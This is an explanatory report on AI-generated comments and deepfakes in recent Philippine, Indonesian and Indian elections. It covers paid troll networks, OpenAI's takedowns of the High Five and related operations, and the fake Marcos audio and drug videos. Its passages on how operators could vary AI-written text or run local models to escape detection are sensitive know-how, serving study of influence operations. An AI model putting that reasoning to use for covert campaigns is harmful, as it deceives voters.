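# Generative AI in Philippine, Indonesian and Indian elections, and how platforms responded

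## Which elections are these, and where do voters meet political content online?

Generative AI, software that produces images, audio, video or text on request, became an ordinary campaign tool in several Asian democracies between 2024 and 2026. Parties used it to make advertisements and songs, and their supporters and opponents used it to fake recordings of rivals. In 2024, Indonesia elected a president in February and India elected a parliament between April and June. The Philippines elected half of its Senate in May 2025, and four Indian states and one territory voted again in April and May 2026.

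This report includes India, although it is outside Southeast Asia, for two reasons. Its parties campaign on the same few platforms as those in the Philippines and Indonesia, mainly Meta's and Google's. Much of the evidence on how many AI-made posts circulated before a vote, how many views they drew and which accounts posted them also comes from India. Such counts are scarcer for the other two countries.

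### The Philippines: an alliance that became a feud

In 2022 Ferdinand Marcos Jr., son of the dictator ousted by a popular uprising in 1986, ran for president of the Philippines. His running mate was Sara Duterte, daughter of the outgoing president, Rodrigo Duterte. Filipinos vote for the two offices separately, and both won by a landslide. Their alliance, the "UniTeam", began to break down soon afterwards. *Midterm Outlooks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that both families had built their power partly on online troll armies, and that after the split the Duterte camp turned its own against the Marcoses.

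The feud then moved into the courts. In February 2025 the House of Representatives, where Marcos's allies held the majority, impeached Sara Duterte over alleged misuse of confidential funds and threats against the president. The Supreme Court voided the impeachment in July, before the Senate had tried her. In March 2025, Philippine police arrested her father on a warrant from the International Criminal Court (ICC) and flew him to The Hague. The charges concern killings in his crackdown on drugs, both as mayor of Davao City and as president. They list 84 murders, which prosecutors call a sample of a far higher toll, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026). The trial began on November 30, 2026, as supporters outside the court chanted "Bring him home!"

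The midterm elections of May 2025 came two months after the arrest. Around 70 million registered voters could help fill some 18,000 posts, but the most important national contest was for 12 of the 24 Senate seats. The Senate tries impeachments, so voters were in effect choosing half the jury for Sara Duterte's. Marcos's slate won six seats and candidates endorsed by the Dutertes won five, with one senator backed by both camps counted in both totals. Two liberals from neither camp won the rest. This was a weak result for a sitting president with the machinery of government behind him.

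The House impeached Duterte a second time in May 2026, and her trial opened in July. In October, prosecutors dropped three of the four charges to speed up the trial, as ABC News' *Philippine vice president testifies in her impeachment trial* (2026) reported, and kept the allegation that she had undeclared wealth. She testified on December 4. The Senate has tentatively set its vote for December 17, according to Xinhua's *Philippine Senate to tentatively vote on VP Sara Duterte impeachment* (2026). Conviction requires two-thirds of the senators, or 16 of 24, and would remove her from office. It could also keep her off the ballot in 2028, when Marcos's single term ends.

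She announced her candidacy for that election in February 2026. In a September Pulse Asia survey, she had between 52% and 60% in all five hypothetical races tested (Kalingag, 2026, *Impeachment?*). Her lead may be shrinking. A later OCTA Research poll, reported in November, showed her smallest lead yet over Leni Robredo, the liberal mayor of Naga City who lost to Marcos in 2022 (Mateo and Flores, 2026, *Sara, Leni gap narrows*).

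Filipinos were also due to choose village and youth councils on November 2, 2026, but the vote did not take place. Congress had already moved it once, from December 2025. In September 2026 it passed a second law, Republic Act 12326, which lengthened the sitting officials' terms to five years and postponed the vote to November 2028. The Supreme Court upheld the law, though a dissenting justice warned that repeated delays weaken the right to vote (Murcia, 2026, *Caguioa questions Supreme Court ruling upholding BSKE postponement*). In late October, a Facebook post falsely said that the vote would go ahead and that candidates could file their papers on October 26, and the election commission published a denial (Damicog, 2026, *Comelec warns public against fake news on 2026 BSKE*). Such a claim can be made without AI. The next nationwide contest in which Philippine campaigns can use generative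 AI is therefore in 2028, when the presidency will be at stake.

### Indonesia: three candidates and one round

Indonesia's presidential election of February 14, 2024 had more than 200 million registered voters and three tickets. One candidate was Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and a former general accused of human rights abuses. He had lost two presidential elections to Joko Widodo, the popular president who was now stepping down. His running mate was Widodo's 36-year-old son, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, who was below the minimum age of 40. Gibran could stand only because the Constitutional Court, whose chief justice was his uncle by marriage, had made an exception for candidates who had held elected regional office.

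Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta, ran as the candidate of change. Ganjar Pranowo, a former governor of Central Java, had the backing of Widodo's own party, which Widodo had quietly abandoned. Prabowo won about 59% of the vote, Anies 25% and Ganjar 16%. There was no run-off because Prabowo had won more than half of the vote and met the rule on regional spread. With a margin that large, a fake would have had to sway tens of millions of people to change the outcome.

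### India: a national vote and five local ones

India's general election ran in seven phases from April 19 to June 1, 2024, and about 640 million people voted. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won 240 of 543 seats, down from 303, and lost its outright majority. It held 293 seats with its partners in the National Democratic Alliance, and Modi began a third term. The main opposition party, the Indian National Congress, nearly doubled its seats to 99.

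Two years later, Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry elected their assemblies. Officials counted the votes on May 4, 2026, and three state governments were voted out. The table gives the results from *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026), written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

| State or territory | Largest party or alliance | Seats | Outgoing government |
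|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal | BJP | 207 of 294 | Trinamool Congress, now 80 seats |
| Tamil Nadu | TVK, founded in 2024 by the film star Vijay | 108 of 234 | DMK, now 59 seats |
| Kerala | Congress-led United Democratic Front | 102 of 140 | Left Democratic Front, now 35 seats |
| Assam | BJP-led National Democratic Alliance | 102 of 126 | The same alliance |
| Puducherry | National Democratic Alliance | 18 of 30 | The same alliance |

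In Tamil Nadu the TVK fell ten seats short of a majority but ended 58 years in which two regional parties had alternated in power. The loudest dispute of the season was over West Bengal's electoral roll and had little to do with AI. A revision of the roll had deleted about nine million names, some 12% of the electorate. The Trinamool Congress said genuine voters would lose their vote, while the BJP said the revision was removing bogus entries and illegal migrants. After the count, the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi alleged that the BJP had stolen more than 100 seats in the state. Fabricated and recycled clips circulated among voters who already had reasons to distrust the process.

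### Public feeds and private messages

The most useful comparison of where people get their news online is the Digital News Report, a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. It measures use "for news", so it leaves out much of the political material that reaches people through jokes, songs and celebrity gossip. It is also an online poll, so it misses everyone who is offline.

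In the Philippines, 70% of survey respondents got news from social media and video networks in 2026, up from 66% a year earlier, while television fell to 42%, according to the fact-checking group Vera Files. Television had stood at 66% in 2020. Facebook leads by a wide margin, but accounts of the survey differ on the exact figures. Vera Files puts its use for news at 79%, with YouTube at 45% and TikTok at 33%, whereas the Inquirer's *Most Filipinos rely on social media for news* puts Facebook at 72% and YouTube at 48%. (The 79% for Facebook alone is higher than the 70% for all social media, so the two figures presumably come from different survey questions.) The Inquirer also lists Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service, at 33%, level with TikTok, and X at 9%.

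Indonesians rely more on private messaging. In the Reuters Institute's *Indonesia* (2026), 56% of respondents used WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, for news, up 13 percentage points in a year. 64% got news from social platforms, with YouTube, Facebook and TikTok all very popular. The same page describes what Indonesians call "homeless" media, outlets that exist only on social media and use bots to copy stories from real news sites, sometimes sensationalising them until they are no longer accurate. Some readers cannot tell the copies from the originals. About 27% of Indonesians were not on the internet, and the survey does not cover them.

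In India, YouTube and WhatsApp were the leading platforms for news among those surveyed, according to Newslaundry's *58% news from YouTube, 56% via WhatsApp* (2026). The figures may not represent the whole electorate, since in earlier years the Indian sample consisted mainly of English-speaking internet users, a small and well-off group of voters. The government banned TikTok in 2020, so short political videos appear on YouTube and on Instagram, which Meta owns along with WhatsApp.

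Public feeds and private chats work differently, which affects almost every number about these elections. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, ranking software selects what people see, often from accounts they have never followed. One post can reach millions of strangers. The company can read it, label it or remove it. Outsiders can often find it too, and see how many people viewed or liked it.

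On WhatsApp a message comes from a friend, a relative or a member of a group, which can have up to 1,024 people in it. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, meaning that only the devices of the sender and the recipients can read them. The company therefore cannot scan chats for a known fake, and it learns what a message contained mainly when a recipient reports it. There is no public count of views. A forwarded video arrives without the name of whoever first posted it, and often without any label or caption that it carried on another platform. WhatsApp does mark messages that have passed through many hands, and it lets users forward those to only one chat at a time. This slows a rumour down but leaves outsiders no better able to measure it. (WhatsApp's Channels, which broadcast one way to any number of followers, work more like a public feed.)

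Campaigns use public pages and private WhatsApp groups together. In Assam, according to a study that Rizwan summarises, political content started on pages linked to leaders, passed through party pages and friendly media outlets, and ended up in WhatsApp groups. Researchers could count public views, but they don't know how many people saw the same clips in family groups. Most figures for reach are therefore minimums, and the size of the shortfall is unknown.

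### Languages, and how people mix them

The Philippines has two official languages, English and Filipino (a standardised form of Tagalog), and well over a hundred others. Cebuano, which many of its speakers call Bisaya, matters most politically after Tagalog because it is the main language of much of the central and southern Philippines, including the Dutertes' home city of Davao. Ilocano and Hiligaynon also have millions of speakers. Indonesia has one national language, Indonesian, which nearly everyone learns at school, and some 700 regional languages, the largest of which are Javanese and Sundanese. India's constitution lists 22 languages. Hindi was the mother tongue of about 44% of the population in the 2011 census, but it is not the main language of any of the five places that voted in 2026. People there mostly speak Bengali, Assamese, Tamil or Malayalam, each of which has its own script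 or variant of one.

People in all three countries commonly mix languages, especially in cities and online, though no census records how often. Linguists call this code-switching. Filipinos call the mixture of Tagalog and English Taglish, and it is ordinary speech in Manila's offices and on its radio and television. The election commission uses it too. Its notice about the cancelled village elections, which Damicog quotes, is in Filipino but uses "Filing ng COC" for the filing of certificates of candidacy, joining an English noun and an English abbreviation with the Filipino word "ng" ("of"). Indonesians mix Indonesian with Javanese or another home language, and younger people in Jakarta add English.

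In India, about a quarter of people told the 2011 census that they spoke more than one language. Many type Hindi in the Roman alphabet mixed with English words, which is known as Hinglish, and spell it as it sounds to them. Politicians also switch languages. Gandhi's post about stolen seats starts in English and then changes to Hindi for "chunav chori" (election theft). Human readers follow this mixture easily, but moderation software often does not, since much of it was trained on text in one language at a time.

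### Four terms

*Synthetic media* means images, audio or video that someone made or substantially altered with generative AI, whether or not they meant to deceive anyone. It includes the chubby cartoon version of Prabowo that his campaign put on posters and in videos, which was obviously not a photograph.

A *deepfake* is synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. In July 2024, Duterte supporters spread a video that appeared to show President Marcos sniffing cocaine. CSIS describes the video as a deepfake.

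A *shallowfake* misleads by ordinary means, such as cutting a clip, slowing it down or giving it a false caption. During the West Bengal campaign, people shared a video of security forces beating a crowd with batons, supposedly in that state. The footage was genuine, so a tool that looks for traces of AI would have found nothing wrong with it. But it came from Bangladesh, where it had appeared during the country's February election. BOOM's fact-checkers noticed that a vehicle's number plate was in Bengali script, while Indian plates must use the Latin alphabet.

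An *influence operation* is an organised attempt to shape public opinion, and it is covert when it hides who is behind it. It can use true stories, shallowfakes, deepfakes or all of them. The Assam study, by the Netherlands-based foundation DAHRD, described one such operation, in which 273 coordinated accounts pushed political messages before the state election. Some operations pay people to post and comment as if they were ordinary citizens, a trade that was established in the Philippines and Indonesia well before generative AI.

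## Who runs paid commenting networks, and what did AI-written text change?

In the Philippines, advertising professionals ran many of the paid commenting networks that existed before ChatGPT. For *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018), the media scholars Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes interviewed 20 people who worked in the trade between December 2016 and December 2017. Some handed over the passwords to their fake accounts, so the researchers could compare the interviews with the posts. They found people working for local politicians, in teams organised much like an advertising campaign. They found no evidence of the "digital sweatshops" they had set out to find, which they had thought might be doing political work, perhaps for clients abroad.

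### From the politician to the person typing

The politician hires a strategist, usually an account director or creative director at a small local agency. Many multinational agencies forbid political contracts. The strategist agrees on the campaign's aims with the client, writes its core messages, and decides which accounts will post what and when. One strategist drafted a presidential campaign's objectives more or less alone because the candidate had no interest in reviewing them.

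The strategist then hires influencers, who own anonymous pages of jokes, inspirational quotes or celebrity gossip with 50,000 to two million followers. These pages carry harmless material for most of the year, but during a campaign their owners slip in paid messages and an agreed hashtag without disclosing the payment. Pay for influencers on the same project depends on how many likes and retweets they get, and a strategist may promise the best performer a new iPhone. Ong and Cabañes found that this competition pushed influencers to invent enemies, talk of crisis and use abusive language.

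The last group, the account operators, run fake profiles and post a set number of comments a day, mostly from scripts, in community groups, under news stories and on rivals' pages. Their job is to make a message look popular enough that real supporters will join in. Most of the operators whom Ong and Cabañes interviewed were junior staff in politicians' offices, who got no extra pay for this work. The researchers also learned of freelancers who earned a daily rate for meeting their quota, and of operators who worked together in offices run like call centres. They suspected one operator, a recent graduate, of sabotaging her own fake profile, because it had only 20 Facebook friends while colleagues who used sexualised photographs had drawn 500.

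These strategists could have automated the commenting in 2016 but chose not to. One of them dismissed bots as "stupid and obvious and easily killed", and said they could not inspire engagement. The strategists wanted people who knew the slang and the jokes. Enthusiasm also mattered. One influencer who managed others said that genuine fans of a candidate produced 30 to 50 posts a day, while people working only for the money produced about five. Software that writes fluent, casual text on request therefore does work that the trade had kept for people.

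Ong and Cabañes found their interviewees through personal introductions in Metro Manila, so the study explains how such teams worked but cannot show how many there were. It also gives no amounts in pesos, since the people they met would not discuss who financed the campaigns. An Oxford University study from the same period put the cost of Rodrigo Duterte's online operation at up to $200,000 and its staff at 400 to 500, according to Global Voices' *'Troll-in-Chief'?* (2017). That is at most $400 to $500 a person. Duterte replied that he had hired online defenders, but only for the 2016 election campaign.

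Indonesians call people who do this work buzzers. The word comes from marketing, where companies paid Twitter users with large followings to create a "buzz" about a product. Politicians began doing the same around the 2012 election for governor of Jakarta. A buzzer can be a well-known person posting under their own name or someone running multiple fake profiles, so the term covers both the influencers and the account operators of the Philippine chain. Like their Philippine counterparts, buzzers often work by the project.

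India's large parties do more of the work themselves. An IT cell is a unit of the party, with branches in the states and often in the districts. It combines paid staff with volunteers who pass messages into WhatsApp groups because they believe in them. Parties also hire consultancies and outside agencies, so India differs from the Philippines only in degree. A party with thousands of volunteers saves less by using AI than an agency that pays people to write comments, because the party already got much of its text for free, while the agency can keep the money it would have paid its writers.

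### Operation "High Five"

The clearest case of a Philippine agency making this switch became public in June 2025, a month after the midterm elections. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that were mass-producing political comments, and it linked the activity to Comm&Sense Inc., a marketing company in Makati, Metro Manila. OpenAI named the operation "High Five" after its five TikTok channels, its many emojis and its cheerful tone.

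OpenAI could reconstruct the process because the operators did most of their office work in ChatGPT. The operators first had the model analyse social media posts about Philippine politics, especially about President Marcos, and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large batches of comments on each theme, in English and Taglish, usually ten words or fewer. Most of the comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice President Sara Duterte, whom some called "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*. The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, apparently for their current client and future ones. They also requested ordinary commercial marketing text, as one would expect of a PR firm with several clients.

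On TikTok, the five channels began posting in mid-February 2025, the month the House impeached Duterte. All five carried the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts then added the AI-written comments underneath. These accounts had posted no videos, followed nobody and typically had ten followers or fewer. On Facebook, the operators commented under news reports from mainstream outlets. Most of the profiles they used had no friends, and the profiles probably dated from mid-December 2024. OpenAI did not report whether people or software did the posting.

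The operation posted at least thousands of comments. None of those that OpenAI found had more than nine replies, likes or shares, and most had none. The operators wrote in their prompts that they aimed to flood Facebook comment sections, but they fell short of that too. They generated several hundred comments for one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, at most a few percent of the roughly 23,000 it received. The TikTok channels appeared to do better, with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each and one or more videos above a million views, although other videos had fewer than 100. OpenAI advised caution about these figures because so many of the comments were fake.

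OpenAI placed High Five in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far their material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. The investigator Ben Nimmo published the scale with the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. In Category 1, the material stays within one community on one platform. Category 2 operations either spread between communities on one platform or, like High Five, post on several platforms without real users taking up the content. In Category 3, real users spread the material on several platforms. An operation reaches Category 4 when mainstream media repeat its material, and Category 5 when celebrities do. It reaches Category 6 if it provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence.

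A rating depends heavily on whether the likes and views are real. In the same report, OpenAI put a Chinese operation at the low end of Category 3 because its posts on X typically drew about 10,000 views each and its two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes in total. OpenAI said it would lower the rating if those numbers turned out to be fake. The scale measures only spread, not whether anyone changed their mind, and a campaign meant to frighten one person can succeed without spreading.

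Some of the High Five case remains unproven. OpenAI did not publish the evidence linking it to Comm&Sense or name the client. Comm&Sense had not answered a request for comment when the Inquirer published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive* that June. The sales pitches said the channels promoted Marcos's agenda, but that is not evidence that the president or his campaign ordered them. OpenAI believes the same operators tried several times to get back onto ChatGPT after the ban.

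### An Israeli firm comments on India's election

A year earlier, OpenAI had caught a foreign contractor doing similar work on the Indian election. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) describes how STOIC, a political campaign management firm, ran accounts from Israel and used ChatGPT to write and edit material for X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and several websites. Most of it concerned the war in Gaza and other Middle Eastern subjects. In May 2024, while Indians were voting, the network began producing comments criticising the ruling BJP and praising the Congress party. OpenAI acted within 24 hours, according to NDTV. The network attracted little engagement.

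The BJP called the operation a "dangerous threat" to democracy and complained that OpenAI should have told the public as soon as it detected it. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, wrote that his party was obviously the target of influence operations "by and/or on behalf of some Indian political parties" (quoted in BOOM's *Meta, OpenAI Combat Manipulated Content Targeting Indian Elections, Sikh Groups*). OpenAI had identified an Israeli contractor but had not mentioned anyone in India paying for the work. The comments are very unlikely to have changed votes in an electorate of hundreds of millions, because they ran so briefly and had so few readers. They show, however, that a firm with no evident base in India could start commenting on its election at almost no notice.

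### Networks that promoted China's interests

China and the Philippines both claim waters in the South China Sea, part of which Filipinos call the West Philippine Sea. Rodrigo Duterte was friendly to Beijing, while Marcos has moved closer to the United States, and networks with links to China have tended to favour the Dutertes. In 2020 Facebook removed a network of 155 accounts that it said originated in China. The accounts had 130,000 followers and promoted both Dutertes and Senator Imee Marcos, the president's sister, according to the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism's *Have you come across pro-China propaganda?* (2025).

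A later operation seems to have used the same kind of local agency that Ong and Cabañes had studied. In April 2025 Senator Francis Tolentino showed a Senate hearing what he said was a contract between the Chinese embassy and InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a Chinese-owned firm in Makati. Garcia (2025), in *Sen. Francis Tolentino accuses Chinese Embassy of financing troll farms*, reported that the papers included an embassy cheque for 930,000 pesos (about $16,800) and a sheet listing 330 Facebook and Twitter accounts, all run by eleven people. The accounts had 53,322 friends and followers between them, an average of about 160 each. The contract's clause on pay for these "keyboard warriors" lists an 8% increase, a total of 24,000 pesos a month and a rate of 10,000 pesos a month, but its wording is too garbled to tell what any one person earned.

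Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (2025) supported much of this with other company documents and interviews with two former employees. The August 2023 contract hired InfinitUs for "guiding public opinion" on Facebook and X. One of its fake Filipino personas, "Vince Dimaano", praised China's Covid vaccine, shared negative articles about Western ones and urged Filipinos to stop fighting China over the sea. In November 2024 the firm reported to the embassy on an "aggressive comment campaign" against Robert Ace Barbers, a congressman who supported new maritime laws. Comments on his Facebook posts rose from several dozen to hundreds late that month, and many accused him of crimes without evidence. Reuters traced at least ten of the accounts and alerted Meta, which removed them.

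The personas included a teacher, a student and a construction worker, according to an investigation by Don Kevin Hapal of the news site Rappler, quoted in Bitter Winter's *Philippines*. The firm instructed each team member to manage at least 20 accounts and produce 700 to 1,000 comments and shares a month. The agreement was worth 3.7 million pesos, about $67,000.

InfinitUs and the embassy both deny running a disinformation campaign. The South China Morning Post reported that Paul Li, who heads the firm, confirmed to senators that it had received the cheque but said it was for different work. China's foreign ministry says that it does not interfere in other countries' affairs. The United States has also used such methods in the Philippines, running fake accounts during the pandemic to undermine confidence in Chinese vaccines, as Reuters had earlier revealed.

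The InfinitUs documents describe people working from scripts, and Reuters does not mention AI-written text. A network on X that the Philippine news site PressOne.PH had been following since November 2024 also showed little sign of AI-written text. Balbedina (2025) counted 223 accounts and 3,458 tweets by April 16, 2025, less than a month before the midterms. The accounts attacked Marcos, spread the fake video of him taking drugs and shared news stories about Sara Duterte. Some had AI-generated profile pictures, but the posts were copies, which made the network easy to find. On November 11, 2024, shortly after Marcos signed the maritime laws, 25 accounts posted the same screenshot with the same caption within four minutes. The Chinese-named accounts at the centre of this burst all dated from September 2024, and X had permanently suspended 24 of them by January.

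AI-written text does appear in "Nine-emdash Line", an operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2025. (The name combines the "nine-dash line", with which China marks its claim to most of the South China Sea, with the long dashes in the posts.) OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) describes a small group of ChatGPT accounts, probably connected to an operation of Chinese origin. Their users generated English posts, mostly for X, that accused Marcos of using drugs and manipulating elections, as well as material about Vietnam, Hong Kong and the United States. The fake drug video that accompanied some posts did not come from OpenAI's models. Most posts drew little or no engagement, and often the only replies came from the network's own accounts. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2.

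The operators had asked ChatGPT to find obscure forums and list common Tibetan names, which OpenAI judged to be more convenient than using an ordinary search engine but not necessarily to give them more capability. Journalists at Philstar.com independently found part of the network on X, where it had continued to operate after OpenAI banned the operators. OpenAI noted similarities with Spamouflage, a long-running network that Meta attributes to Chinese law enforcement, but found no technical link. OpenAI's *Tech and Tariffs* describes a later operation that shared some of the same images of Marcos, but the company said the overlap was not enough to establish a connection.

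In 2026 the networks moved to busier discussions. That February the Chinese embassy attacked PCIJ on Facebook as a tool of the United States, after PCIJ had reissued its guide to pro-China propaganda as a video. The post went up just before midnight, and PCIJ (2026) found that 107 accounts, with nearly three million followers between them, shared it within two hours. Well-known pro-Duterte influencers were among the first. Democracy.net.ph examined more than 640 accounts that had reacted to the embassy's posts and rated 219 of them as having a medium to high likelihood of being fake. The signs included posting at all hours, posting at one-minute intervals, and AI-generated portraits. These ratings are probabilities, and they do not show that all the suspect accounts belonged to one network, since just over 20 of the 128 accounts with the strongest signs of being fake had criticised the embassy.

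Later that spring, two separate networks turned up in comments on the Facebook pages of left-wing Philippine student groups, unions and parties. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described both in *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026). The lab identified 50 Spamouflage profiles that were using the pages to attack Marcos and support Sara Duterte for president. The domestic network accused the activists of belonging to the country's communist insurgency. Filipinos call this red-tagging, and it often comes before harassment or physical violence.

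DFRLab has moderate confidence that the domestic network was connected to an army civil-military operations battalion or to people affiliated with it. It relied on public evidence, such as which pages followed one another, so it could not tell whether soldiers, their supporters or a private contractor ran the accounts, and it does not claim that the armed forces ordered the campaign. Both networks posted AI-generated images and formulaic comments, and many of the domestic network's comments were word-for-word copies.

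Neither network attracted much genuine engagement, but that may not matter on a small page. In one screenshot from the League of Filipino Students, every visible comment came from one of the two operations. High Five's comments were lost among 23,000 under a national broadcaster's post, but a few dozen accounts could take over a student group's discussion. Students who see strangers calling the group terrorists on its page have reason to worry, even if nobody likes the comments.

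### Where AI saved labour

The table separates what investigators traced to generative AI from the rest. A network with no such finding may still have used a chatbot, because short comments contain few signs of how someone wrote them. OpenAI could be certain about its own cases only because it had the prompts.

| Operation | Investigator | AI-made material | Other material and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
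| InfinitUs, from 2020 | Reuters | None reported | Scripts, stock photographs, fake profiles |
| Zero Zeno, 2024 | OpenAI | Comments, including some on India | Accounts on several platforms |
| X network, 2024–25 | Balbedina | Some profile pictures | Identical captions, screenshots, news links |
| High Five, 2025 | OpenAI | Comments, reply themes, sales pitches | TikTok channels, near-empty profiles |
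| Nine-emdash Line, 2025 | OpenAI | Posts against Marcos | A fake video from another source |
| Embassy posts, 2026 | PCIJ | Some profile portraits | Real influencers, generic comments |
| Activist pages, 2026 | DFRLab | Images | Formulaic and copied comments |

AI most obviously lowered the cost of writing comments, though people were already producing them in great numbers. If all 11 members of the InfinitUs team met their quotas, they turned out between 7,700 and 11,000 comments and shares a month. A team that size could have produced High Five's total, which was somewhere in the thousands. ChatGPT could save the wages of the people who thought up the comments. It could also express one theme in hundreds of ways, which removes the clue that led PressOne.PH to the 25 accounts it found, and it could do so in Taglish for someone who does not speak it.

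AI also saved work higher up the chain. In 2017 a strategist read the public mood, chose the themes and wrote the plan for the client. In High Five, ChatGPT did part of all three tasks. The pitches may explain why clients would keep paying for comments that nobody liked. A client who sees only a report can count thousands of comments and five channels, but can't easily tell how many readers were real. InfinitUs sent its embassy client similar progress reports. If agencies earn their fees by showing activity, AI is useful to them even when it persuades no voters. That would fit with the High Five operators' repeated attempts to return.

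Accounts remained a separate expense. High Five's comments were fluent enough, but they came from profiles with no friends or history, which platforms can easily spot and readers can easily ignore. An operator can build a more convincing profile over months or buy one. Two of the Spamouflage profiles on the activist pages had posted a logo that led to a Telegram channel selling Facebook accounts. A former InfinitUs employee told Reuters that the firm had bought likes and followers for its news outlet.

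None of these operations used a language model to create an audience. The embassy's attack on PCIJ spread overnight because people with large followings chose to share it, and the anonymous influencers of 2017 had spent years attracting readers with jokes and quotes before promoting a candidate to them. Spamouflage tried to do without such people. It took over an existing Facebook group, renamed it "Philippines fact sharing", posted a protest video and used bots to like it, but no real community formed.

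Using a commercial chatbot also leaves a record with the AI company. InfinitUs was exposed through leaked contracts and former employees, whereas High Five's operators had typed their themes, comments and sales pitches into a chatbot whose owner was looking for such activity. An agency that runs a downloadable model on its own computers would leave no such record with an AI company, so investigators would have to start from the commenting accounts, as PressOne.PH did.

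## How was synthetic media used in Philippine politics?

Operation High Five's AI-written comments drew almost no response. Fake recordings of politicians reached many more people, and Philippine officials treated one of them, an audio clip from April 2024, as a national security threat.

### A false order to the armed forces

The clip circulated as a video of two minutes and 14 seconds, in which an AI-generated voice that sounded like President Marcos spoke over images of the South China Sea dispute. The voice told "our brave soldiers" to retaliate against China if necessary. It also said a secret "gentlemen's agreement" that Rodrigo Duterte had allegedly made with China's president, Xi Jinping, was treason. VERA Files' *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte's 'gentlemen's agreement' with China treason FAKE* (2024) quotes at length from the speech, which switches between English and Tagalog.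 The script stayed close to the news. On April 10 the real Marcos had said he was "horrified" by the idea of such an agreement, and Senator Risa Hontiveros had asked for an inquiry, saying that it would be treason if it existed.

A member of the public alerted police to an audio clip in which the Philippine president appeared to ask the military to act against another country, according to Atlas News' *Pro-Duterte group or individual likely behind deepfake audio of Philippine president* (2024). On the evening of April 23, the president's communications office denied that he had given such an order and called the clip an audio deepfake, Esguerra (2024) reported in *PCO warns vs. PBBM 'deepfake' asking AFP to act against another nation*.

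In *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat*, a master's dissertation at Auckland University of Technology, Zagrusvon (2025) estimated that the official warning came between 72.5 and 96.5 hours after the video was uploaded. News reports had named a YouTube channel called Dapat Balita as the source, but the channel had disappeared, and the upload time with it. Zagrusvon therefore used a third-party service that estimates channels' daily views. It showed about 1.24 million views in the 24 hours to 8 p.m. Manila time on April 20 and a large negative figure for the next day, which can happen when a channel loses a popular video or YouTube removes fake views. Zagrusvon placed the upload in the first of those 24-hour periods. The warning was issued at 8:31 p.m. on April 23.

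The *Manila Bulletin* repeated the warning about two hours later, and other national outlets followed overnight. Zagrusvon found no outlet that had challenged the clip before the government did. The surviving traces showed no label or warning from any platform.

The start time is the least certain part of this reconstruction. The video title that best matches the clip has an upload date of April 21 in New Zealand time, a day that began in Manila just as the estimated window closed. However, VERA Files dated a TikTok copy to April 20, which by itself implies a delay of at least 68 hours. The missing label is harder to interpret because outsiders can no longer view the original YouTube page, and a platform's software may have flagged the clip without showing users anything.

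People kept sharing the clip after the denial, and VERA Files found that it was still gaining attention when the fact check was published on May 10. The original TikTok upload drew 149,900 likes and 11,800 comments before it came down. Officials at first suspected a foreign actor, while a deputy speaker of the House pointed to someone in the south of the country. On April 27 the communications office announced a "possible source" but said it was still investigating that person's role.

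### The drug video

Three months later, Duterte supporters released the video that appeared to show Marcos sniffing cocaine. Filipinos came to call it the "polvoron" video, after a crumbly local sweet made with powdered milk. In 2021, Duterte, then president, had already said that one of the candidates to succeed him used the drug, and Marcos had tested negative.

VERA Files' *Polvoron video crumbles* traces the video's release. Harry Roque, Duterte's former spokesman, told supporters in Canada that a video was coming and was "not AI". It was shown publicly the next day, July 22, 2024, at a pro-Duterte rally in Los Angeles, just before Marcos's annual address to Congress. Its main promoter was Claire Contreras, a vlogger known as Maharlika who had once supported Marcos. She did not say where the footage came from. Three weeks later she read out an unidentified report that found no tampering,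 but she could not explain how she knew the man in the video was Marcos.

The government responded within about a day. On July 23 the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) and the national police presented a comparison of the man's outer ear with the president's, and concluded from the differences that he was someone else (Tupas, 2024, *NBI, PNP findings show 'polvoron' video fake*). The comparison did not show whether anyone had used AI, since a lookalike would also have had different ears.

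Independent fact-checkers needed more than a month to assess the video. VERA Files sent the July copy to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian team that examines suspected AI fakes for journalists, but the picture quality was so poor that most results were inconclusive. On August 25 Contreras posted a sharper copy, and this time the unit found signs of a face swap, in which software lays one person's face over another's. A sudden movement, or an object passing in front of the face, can interrupt the swap and expose the original face. In one tool's output, the lower jaw looked different from the rest of the face, which the unit interpreted as such an interruption. Another tool gave 67% confidence that the face was manipulated. GetReal Labs, an American forensics company, had meanwhile compared the ears, which a face swap usually leaves unchanged, with Marcos's and also found differences.

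In April 2025 another vlogger, Vicente "Pebbles" Cunanan, told a House hearing that Roque was behind the video and had told her about a raw version and an "enhanced" one edited to make the man look like Marcos. She believed neither version showed the president. Days later the NBI filed complaints of inciting to sedition against Roque and Contreras, according to PhilSTAR Life's *NBI files sedition raps vs. Harry Roque, vlogger Maharlika* (2025). Roque thanked the bureau and said the case would finally prove the video authentic. By then the clip had been in use for nine months, including by the network on X that PressOne.PH was following.

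### The 2025 campaign

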